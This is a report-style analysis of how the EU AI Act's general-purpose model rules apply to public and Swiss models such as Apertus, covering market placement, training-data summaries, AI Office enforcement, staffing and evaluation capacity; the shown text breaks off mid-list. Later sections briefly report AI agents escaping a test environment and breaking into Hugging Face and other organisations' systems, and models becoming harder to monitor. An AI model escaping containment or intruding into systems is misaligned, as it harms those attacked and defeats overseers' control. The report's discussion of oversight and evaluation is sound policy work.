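Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the official text of the Act, is marked as relevant to the EEA, but this marking does not affect Switzerland.

Under Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act, a provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has to comply wherever it is based. Without this rule, the Act would not cover most of the leading models, whose makers are American or Chinese.

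According to the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository for the first time counts as placing it on the market, provided that people can download it "on the Union market". Offering hosted access counts too. When the first Apertus came out, Swisscom (2025), the project's Swiss telecoms partner, referred users abroad to the Public AI Inference Utility, which runs the model for them.

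Apertus writes in the EU's languages, and its developers publish documents written for the AI Act. Any objection from the Swiss institutes that they do not target EU customers therefore looks weak, even though the EU's general rules on online product sales do not treat a website as targeting EU customers merely because they can open it. The developers have also entered on the EU's own form a date on which they placed Apertus 1.5 on the EU market, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they never did.

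The Swiss team could leave the EU market, at least on paper, by ruling out distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". A German software company that built Apertus into a product anyway would then be responsible, as the model's provider, for training done in Lugano. The team could not exclude the EU for versions already published, because their Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable.

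### The Apertus 1.5 summary

Every provider must publish a form summarizing its training data. The main entries in the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) are as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provider | Swiss National AI Institute |
| Authorised representative | Only the template's own instruction |
| Placed on the EU market | 14 July 2026 |
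| Last update of the summary | 17 July 2026 |
| Model dependencies | N/A |
| Text | 17 trillion tokens |
| Images | 1 million to 1 billion |
| Audio | 10,000 to 1 million hours |
| Newest pre-training data | 28 April 2026 |
| Crawlers used | Yes |
| Data from users | No |
| Signatory to the Code of Practice | No |

It is not entirely clear who the provider of Apertus is. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin lists the Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH Zurich and EPFL lead. The two universities also jointly run the Swiss National AI Institute. If the institute has no legal personality, the European Commission would presumably have to address any letter to ETH Zurich and EPFL.

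The placement date is ten days before the public announcement of 24 July. The team probably uploaded the files before announcing them, and under the guidelines the upload counts as placement. Providers are supposed to complete the summary before placement. This one is dated three days after placement, though an earlier version may have existed.

The entry under model dependencies is "N/A", even though version 1.5 continues the training of version 1. The Commission regards a provider's later training as work on the same model, which would explain the entry. If so, the model reached the market in September 2025 rather than July 2026. Both dates fall after the August 2025 cut-off, so the deadlines do not change.

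The copyright entries matter more. According to Recital 106 of the Act, a provider must respect EU opt-outs even if it trained its model in a country with different copyright law. Swiss copyright law lets researchers copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and gives rightsholders no comparable way to opt out.

The Apertus team goes further than most developers. It excluded websites that had opted out through robots.txt as of January 2025, including older copies of those sites dating back to 2013. But it reused the same list for version 1.5, whose newest data dates from April 2026. A newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 may be missing from that list. This does not prove a breach, because the web archives behind the datasets may have respected the newspaper's block themselves, but a rightsholder would have good reason to ask whether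 its opt-out was respected.

The list of datasets contains a smaller inconsistency. The team states that it excluded "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result under the same terms. Yet it lists People's Speech, a speech collection, as partly share-alike. The team notes that it used only the permissive parts of two other collections with mixed licences, but does not say so for People's Speech.

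In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an evaluation dated 5 August, the Dublin lab AIAL complained mainly about the section on crawlers, where the Apertus team ticked "yes" and gave no details. That section scored close to zero and pulled the transparency grade down to a C, well below the B+ in the lab's December table.

### A code of practice of its own

The team has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, but it has published a file called "Apertus_EU_Code_of_Practice". The summary cites that file for an outline of the team's copyright policy. The link leads to the files of the first Apertus, which handled only text, whereas version 1.5 was also trained on images and sound.

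A provider that publishes its own code does not get the credit that signatories of the Code get when the AI Office sets a fine, but it can use its own code as evidence that it complies by other means. Signing would require little of the team while Apertus remains exempt from most of the Code's paperwork.

The Swiss team does not seem indifferent to the law, despite the missing signature. Two advisers from the Swiss law firm Vischer worked with the team on the first version, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues write that they designed their data filtering to comply with the Act's data provisions. The Dublin researchers e-mailed providers about their summaries and reported replies from two, including the Swiss team. AIAL's *Updates from Providers!* (2026), published days before version 1.5, calls the Apertus summary a "role model".

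### Does Apertus need a representative in the EU?

Article 54, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a non-EU provider to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answers reasoned requests from the AI Office. The Office may deal with the representative instead of the provider.

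A representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and must tell the AI Office why.

Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, which almost certainly explains the empty field in the Apertus summary. But the summary still includes the template's instruction that the field applies only to providers outside the EU. The Swiss institute is outside the EU, so readers would expect the field to be filled in. A short note about the exemption would have explained why it is empty.

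Apertus probably keeps the open-source exemption, but the Commission could ask about its download page. Users on Hugging Face must share their e-mail addresses and accept an acceptable-use policy before they can download Apertus 1.5. The guidelines treat compulsory collection of personal data like a charge for the model, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A model with such a charge does not count as open source.

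The team does not seem to earn anything from the addresses. It might want them to tell users about new versions. It plans to release updated parameters at least twice a year, partly to deal with requests to delete personal data, and strongly advises users to switch to them. That would be a sensible reason, though it concerns data protection more than security. The Commission accepts restrictions in a use policy if they are aimed at significant risks to safety or fundamental rights, are proportionate and do not single out particular users.

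If the Commission took the strict view, Apertus would lose the exemption. Its lack of a representative would then be an infringement, and the two documentation duties would also apply. The team could avoid the question by removing the form from the download page.

### What would change at 10^25 FLOP

The large Apertus 1.5 has used roughly three quarters of the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A provider's first new duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. The Commission expects the provider to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. For a new Apertus trained from scratch, the two weeks could therefore start once the team had fixed the model's size and its time on the Alps supercomputer, months before release.

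The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its compute during training and afterwards. If the provider crosses the threshold and does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider for the missing notification.

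The open-source exemptions would end at the same time, so the institutes would need a representative and formal documentation. The paperwork should not be very hard for a team that already publishes its code, data and intermediate versions. Evaluating and reducing systemic risks would take more work.

The cybersecurity duty also covers a model's physical infrastructure where appropriate, in which case an EU regulation would in effect set security requirements for a Swiss federal supercomputer.

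### Swiss law and Swiss testers

Switzerland has no equivalent of the AI Act. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided against a comprehensive AI law. It chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, to adapt existing laws mostly sector by sector, and to add non-binding measures such as voluntary industry commitments. It gave its departments until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for public consultation. Parliament must then pass a bill, and opponents can force a referendum, so new rules are unlikely to bind the Apertus team before 2028.

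Even then they may require little of a model developer. The convention obliges states to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it contains no compute threshold and no counterpart to the AI Act's duties for systemic risk.

Ordinary Swiss law applies to Apertus. The Swiss AI Initiative's *About Apertus* states that the developers took account of Swiss data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act's transparency duties. When the canton of Ticino translates its files with Apertus for its own use, Swiss data protection rules matter much more than EU law.

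Under Swiss law, no authority is responsible for testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities. Switzerland was also not a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024.

Switzerland has people who could do the work, many of them at the universities that built Apertus. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the Zurich company LatticeFlow AI developed COMPL-AI, a set of benchmarks based on the AI Act's requirements. Florian Tramèr, an ETH professor who studies attacks on AI models, advised the Apertus team. But ETH experts would be examining a model their own employer helped build. Their review is useful during development but is a poor substitute for an independent assessment.

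### What could the AI Office enforce?

The AI Office would probably get an answer if it asked for documents. Providers submit them through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission, and a Swiss university can use it as easily as a French one. The Office can test a released version of Apertus without anyone's permission, because it can download the parameters and run the model on its own computers. But it would depend on the institutes for unpublished test results and for access to a model before release.

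If they refused, Swiss law would limit the EU's options. The Swiss Criminal Code forbids official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorisation, so EU officials would need authorisation to collect evidence in Lugano.

A fine would be harder to enforce. The cap on the fine could well exceed €15 million, given the size of both institutes' budgets. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Commission can enforce its fines through the courts of the member states, but it has no such route in Switzerland. The Lugano Convention, under which Swiss and EU courts recognise each other's civil judgments, does not cover administrative fines. Article 299 also exempts states, and the institutes might claim that exemption as federal bodies, even though they are separate legal persons.

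The representative would not solve this problem, since Article 101 allows fines only against providers. The Commission might instead deduct a fine from its own payments to the two institutes, which both take part in EU research programmes. EU financial rules let it subtract what a debtor owes from what it owes the debtor. Using grant money this way would be legally contentious and look hostile, so it seems plausible only after a long and deliberate refusal.

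The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The institutes could block new downloads from the EU within a day, and the addresses they collect would let them contact many earlier users. But they could not retrieve copies already downloaded, and an order to the institutes would not shut down a service that another company runs. Gosign's *Apertus* (2026), a page in a German company's model catalogue, offered the first 70B version on servers in the EU for about €1.44 per million tokens in October 2026.

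The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models also don't give the Commission a direct power over Hugging Face. A national authority could try to use the Digital Services Act, which provides for orders to hosting services to act against illegal content, but a court might first have to decide whether a model that breaches the AI Act is "illegal content".

The risk of losing users gives the institutes a stronger reason to cooperate than the threat of a fine. Apertus is less capable than other open-weight models, and its developers promote it largely for its compliance with European rules. A European hospital or ministry that chose it for that reason would probably drop it after a public finding that it broke those rules.

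## Who may assess a general-purpose model, Brussels or the member states?

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most of the products built on these models. They can test an open public model, but they cannot order its provider to change or withdraw it. The Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it sent questions to more than 30 companies. It has not named a public developer among them.

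### How the Act divides the work

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. The member states' market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, supervise most AI systems. If a Spanish town builds a chatbot on ALIA, for example, a Spanish authority supervises the chatbot and the Commission supervises ALIA.

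The AI Omnibus moved supervision of some AI systems to Brussels as well. Under the 2024 version of Article 75, the AI Office could already supervise a system if its provider had also developed the model inside it. The Office has had sole competence for these systems since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the rule also applies when the model and the system come from two companies in the same group. It also covers AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, according to an article on the legal publishing site Mondaq. National authorities remain responsible in some exceptional cases, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

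The original proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), lists delays in designating national authorities among the problems the reform should solve. It also points out that member states would no longer have to pay for the supervision that moved to Brussels.

| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model, whoever made it | The Commission, through the AI Office |
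| A chatbot that a town builds on somebody else's model | The national authority |
| A chatbot that the model's own provider builds | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| An AI system inside a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office, with exceptions |

The change matters to a public developer mainly if that developer also builds products. If Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs ran a chatbot on its own PLLuM model, the AI Office would normally supervise both. The supervisor is harder to determine for consortia because their members do not form a corporate group. If one OpenEuroLLM partner built a chatbot on the project's model, the supervisor would depend on whether that partner counted as a provider of the model.

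The AI Office has stronger powers over these systems than over models. It can inspect a system provider's premises and interview people during the inspection, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, do not provide for inspections. The AI Office therefore could not use these articles to inspect a university that only publishes a model's parameters, but it might be able to inspect one that also runs a public chatbot on the model.

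### What a national authority can do about a model

Suppose several Spanish chatbots built on ALIA give dangerous medical advice, and the Spanish authority suspects the model is at fault. The authority can act against the chatbots and, if necessary, order their providers to take them offline, but it cannot order BSC to change ALIA.

The authority can ask BSC for technical documentation, but BSC may have none, because open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the duty to produce it. The authority can also download ALIA and test it, as anyone may.

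To go further, a national authority must ask the Commission to use its powers over a model. Article 88(2) allows this when it is necessary and proportionate for the authority's work, but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. For systems that only the AI Office supervises, however, the recitals to the Omnibus give the Office four months to tell a national authority whether it will act, and require it to explain a refusal.

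If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75(3) requires the AI Office to supply the information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Most rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so the provision will be of little use before then.

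The member states also have some collective influence through the AI Board, in which each has one representative. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but the Board has no veto.

### From questions to fines

The Commission usually starts with a request for information under Article 91. It can demand from a provider the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that providers would have to answer such requests, and give access to models where necessary, from August 2026.

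If a provider's answers do not show whether it complies, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, whether or not the paperwork is complete. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Office can demand access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. It can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to do the evaluation. Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.

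Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make them legally binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law. This option might suit a public consortium, which could more easily promise independent testing before its next release than pay a fine of millions of euros.

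Article 101 sets a single maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, including for providers that fail to answer a request or refuse access to a model. Mondaq applies this maximum to those cases. Christoph gives a lower one of €7.5 million or 1 percent, which appears to be a mistake. The lower figures match Article 99(5), on false information given to national authorities and certification bodies. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

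Under Articles 92 and 101, the Commission must also adopt implementing acts that set out in detail how the AI Office evaluates models, how it selects outside experts, and what safeguards a provider has in proceedings that could end in a fine. For cases about AI systems, the Omnibus adds a power to make rules on limitation periods and access to the case file.

### Who can prompt an investigation

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, but need not. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work.

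Firms that build products on a model can complain to the Commission under Article 89(2) if they suspect that its provider has broken the rules. They must explain why they qualify to complain, give their reasons and sign the complaint. A small company that relies on EuroLLM could complain if the model's training-data summary were missing.

A resident who uses a company's product can't report a breach of the rules on models through the AI Office's general complaints tool, which excludes such breaches, according to Help Net Security. People who work for a provider can use a separate whistleblower tool to report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. It covers any provider of a general-purpose model, so a researcher in a university consortium that provides one could use it too.

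### The requests of August 2026

The Commission most likely sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a partner at Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU, and writes partly from first-hand experience.

Mondaq instead dates the requests to 29 August, which is too late. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had already said by 26 August that more than 30 companies had received them. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Mondaq may have confused the date of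 her post with that of the requests.

The Commission sent one set of questions, about safety and security, to developers of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by Euractiv, it asked how the companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model and how they monitor its use after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations.

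The other set went to companies that had published no detailed training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to supply a summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The Commission had given "more than 30" as the number of recipients for the safety and copyright questions together. Virkkunen's figures in October also add up to about 30, with about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq and Nemko Digital both count more than 30 recipients of the copyright questions alone, but that number is probably the total for both subjects.

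Each request was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Mondaq explains that providers of AI systems under the AI Office's sole supervision do not have to answer a "simple" request. This exemption does not seem to help model providers, because Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests and Article 101 allows fines for failing to answer.

### Did any public developer receive one?

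The Commission has not published a list of recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). None of the reports names a university, a supercomputing centre or a ministry.

Public developers are unlikely to have received the safety questions, because their models are far from the frontier. They could have received the copyright questions, since some of the 30 or so recipients are in Europe and a public project without a training-data summary might fit the Commission's criteria. But the reports mention only companies, and projects that had been talking to the AI Office would probably not have received them.

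According to Christoph, developers that have not signed the Code of Practice can expect the Office to send more requests and ask for more detail under the Commission's guidelines. That would apply to the Apertus team, which has not signed.

### What has followed

The Commission has since turned its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

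On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

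Both companies' answers arrived on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on the French technology site KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

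That pace would resemble that of early enforcement under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Christoph, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but the first cases produced no fines in the first year.

The case could also matter to universities. The incidents happened during internal testing, and the Act exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could nevertheless treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that arise in development. If the Commission takes this view and the courts accept it, a public consortium whose model is above the systemic-risk threshold could be held responsible for what the model does during internal testing.

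### A consortium crosses the line

A hypothetical consortium of universities plans an open model with 120 billion parameters, all of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training would take 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, 8 percent above the systemic-risk threshold. The partners approve the plan and its computing time on 1 March 2027. Their agreement names the coordinating university as the provider.

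The university now knows that its model will meet the condition in Article 51, so under Article 52 it must notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 March at the latest. It does not have to notify its national authority or the centre that lends it a supercomputer. The notification contains the compute estimate and an explanation of the method.

The university may also contest the classification, but the extra duties apply in the meantime. The Commission alone decides, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its decision. If the Commission rejects the university's arguments, it adds the model to its public list.

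The consortium then has to test its own model under Article 55 and write the technical documentation it was previously exempt from. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see this documentation, including the test results, at any time. If the university has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, it must also send the Office a report before release.

The AI Office may evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, but the Act does not require it to do either. The university also does not need the Commission's approval to publish the model. The consortium decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, much as a company would.

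An outside evaluation of an open model is most useful before release, but it is not entirely clear whether the AI Office could force the university to hand over a model not yet on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases may provide an answer. Until then, the Office would do better to ask for access in a structured dialogue, and the university would have good reason to agree.

Suppose the consortium releases the model in November 2027 and it later contributes to a serious cyberattack. The university must report the incident to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Office can request test results, evaluate the model and ask for changes. If the university refuses, the Commission can fine it. National authorities can act against products that contain the model, but the Commission handles the case about the model itself.

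### Models below the line

If the consortium trained the same model on 13 trillion tokens, the training would use about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The consortium would not have to notify anyone, and the Commission's tools would apply to the model only in part.

| Tool | Model below the line | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Art. 91 | Yes, to check the basic duties | Yes, also to check the safety duties |
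| Evaluation, Art. 92 | Only if information is insufficient to check compliance | Also to investigate systemic risks |
| Corrective measures, Art. 93 | Yes, but not an order to reduce systemic risk | Yes, including risk reduction |
| Fines, Art. 101 | Yes | Yes |
| Alert from the scientific panel, Art. 90 | Yes | Yes |

For an open-source model in this group, the AI Office would mainly check the copyright policy and the training-data summary. It can also ask whether the licence qualifies as open source and whether the compute estimate is right. If it evaluated the model for compliance, it might test whether the model could recite texts from sources missing from the summary. It would have no reason under Article 53 to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

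The panel could raise an alert about such a danger in any general-purpose model. But Article 92 allows evaluations of systemic risk only for models classified as posing it, so the Commission would probably have to designate the model before it could demand access for this purpose. If the model is open, the AI Office could download a copy and test it before designation.

It is unclear whether the AI Office would assess public models. Its safety team had 38 people in July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems a sensible use of a small team, but it would make public models a low priority.

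The AI Act does not require the AI Office, the scientific panel or a national authority to test a model below the systemic-risk threshold. Spanish towns could therefore use assistants built on ALIA for years before any public authority examined the model for dangerous capabilities, and neither BSC nor the authorities would have broken the Act.

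## How many people does the AI Office have to evaluate models, and what can they do?

About 40 people work in the AI Office's AI safety unit, which deals with systemic risks and evaluates models. They supervise the leading American and Chinese developers as well as Europe's own. The Commission plans to hire about 40 more people across this unit and the compliance unit in 2027, and it pays outside specialists to design tests. By a rough estimate, the unit could thoroughly examine about ten models a year. A public model would be a low priority, though also one of the cheapest to test.

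### Counting the staff

In a reply reported by Agence Europe in June 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit. Journalists gave slightly lower figures for the unit just before enforcement began on 2 August: 36 in Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 38 in Soares, and 37 in Politico, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The latest figure, from the New York Times on 27 September, is about 40 people, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

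These figures are close enough that all could be right. A few people may have left or joined during the summer, and some counts may leave out staff on loan from national governments.

AP reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". AP probably mistook current staff for new hires, since no other report mentions so many new arrivals that week and Soares also gives 38 as the size of the existing safety unit.

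The safety and compliance units together had 71 people at about the same time, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That leaves about 34 for compliance. The two units are roughly half of the Office, which a Commission official put at about 145 people in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The Office's other four units work on research, innovation policy and uses of AI in fields such as health, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*.

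The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought it to about 160, but by summer 2026 it had about 145.

In November 2025, MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the office planned to add 53 people. They would handle the enforcement work that the AI Omnibus would move to Brussels and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. Much of that work concerns AI products rather than models.

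The current plan is smaller. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call published in July, estimates about 40 openings during 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance units. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. But the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and the long-term budget that starts in 2028, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel recruitment.

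### Who works in the safety unit

Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Virkkunen. The Commission does not publish the names of junior officials, so outsiders can identify only a few of them. Jan Brauner, the unit's first employee, came from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. Simon Möller, who leads work on AI safety, used to work for Google in Zurich.

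tportal also names Wout Schellaert, who helped OpenAI with safety evaluations in 2023 as an outside contractor. He joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. At least two other people, or possibly Schellaert and one other, moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025, if the LinkedIn posts that Transformer found are accurate. Losing two experienced testers would hurt a unit of 40 much more than a large laboratory.

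The Commission was slow to fill the senior posts. The safety unit had no permanent head from the Office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse. Until then, Lucilla Sioli led the unit while running the Office. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and about two decades of experience in digital policy, but no direct background in AI safety. That may matter less for a head of unit, who has to steer cases through the Commission, than for the people who run the tests.

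Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Office had still not filled it a year later. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. The Office therefore wrote its guidelines and helped produce the Code of Practice without a lead scientific adviser.

### Pay, contracts and recruitment

The Commission began recruiting for the AI Office in March 2024, when it sought AI technology specialists to work as contract agents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. It hired 27 of them in two rounds, in March and July of that year. In December it advertised for lawyers and policy officers (European Commission, *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds*, 2024). The July 2026 call is for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and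 paralegals.

Of these four groups, only the technology specialists would carry out model evaluations. The Commission wants people who know about biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control, and others who can build testing software or protect a model's parameters from theft. It does not say how many of the 40 posts will go to these specialists. Perhaps half is a realistic guess, since a formal investigation also needs lawyers and people who track deadlines and documents.

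New staff get a contract for one year, which the Commission can extend to a total of six. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy for a lawyer in the compliance unit, offers the same type of contract. An expert with a permanent university post or a well-paid job in industry would take a considerable risk by moving to Brussels on these terms.

Advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. This is good pay by the standards of most European employers, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, according to Transformer. The Commission could not match that even if it doubled its pay, so it has to attract people who want to do this work.

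The hiring process also rules out many potential candidates. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's standard recruitment tests. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks there is also an unwritten wish to spread jobs across the 27 nationalities. The process takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs before it ends, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute.

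Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain wants the Commission to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication. Longer contracts would probably be the easiest of these to offer, since they would not disrupt the pay scale for the Commission's other staff.

### What a systemic-risk evaluation takes

Before they test a model, evaluators have to decide what would count as dangerous. For biological weapons, they might list the steps needed to make a pathogen, find out which ones most untrained people fail at, and ask how much help from a model would change that. They then choose tests that measure this kind of help and set a threshold for concern. A high score on a biology exam is not enough to show that a model is dangerous, because it may answer questions about viruses correctly without being able to guide somebody through laboratory work.

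Evaluators also need a version of the model with few safety restrictions, because a model that refuses all dangerous questions may still be able to answer them. For a closed model, they depend on the developer to provide this version. They can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it themselves to remove the refusals, and they should, because malicious users can do the same.

Agents need an environment to work in when they are tested. For cyberattacks, this is a simulated network with realistic computers and weaknesses, closed off from the internet. Building one is difficult, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

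Each area of risk, such as computer security, biology or manipulation, needs its own specialists. An expert in computer security, for example, cannot judge whether a protocol for growing a virus would work. Some work also requires many volunteers. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. They have to recruit the participants, give them days or weeks to work, and pay experts to grade the results.

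Computing power is a much smaller problem. Processing one token with the 70-billion-parameter Apertus takes about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so a single H100-class chip at 40 percent utilisation could process a billion tokens in about 100 hours. Chips work less efficiently when a model writes text, because it produces one token at a time. But even if the job took ten times as long, it would cost about €2,000 at €2 per chip-hour. Leading commercial models cost more to test because they are larger and reason at length, but the cost is still small compared with the salaries of the people who design the tests and read the results.

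Automated tests can finish within days once somebody has built them. Adversarial testing across several risk areas probably takes a small team several weeks, and an uplift study can take months.

The AI Office has some practical experience of evaluating models. In July 2025 it took part in a joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was one of three members to run the agent tests for cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). So it can run such tests, at least with partners who share the work of designing them.

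### How many models are there to evaluate?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. Not all of these models are on the EU market, and developers replace old ones quickly, but the safety unit already had only about one employee for each model in the 2025 count.

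The number of developers is a better guide to the workload than the number of models, since one company's models have much in common. In August, the Commission sent its safety questions to about ten companies, so there are about four people for each company. Besides testing the company's models, those four would have to read its safety reports, follow its new releases and investigate its incidents.

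As a rough estimate, suppose 24 of the unit's people can run tests, and a full evaluation takes six of them eight weeks. In a year of 44 working weeks, they could complete 22 evaluations if they did nothing else. If they spent half their time on other duties, they could complete 11, or about one for each company that received the safety questions. Several of these companies release more than one major model a year.

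The numbers of testers and weeks are guesses. Better tools would raise the total, but a serious investigation would lower it. If the Commission opens formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, part of the unit will probably spend months on those two companies.

### The €9 million tender

The Commission is also buying expertise from outside. In May 2025 it opened a tender worth €9 million for technical help with assessing systemic risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots:

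1. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks;
2. cyber offence;
3. loss of control;
4. harmful manipulation;
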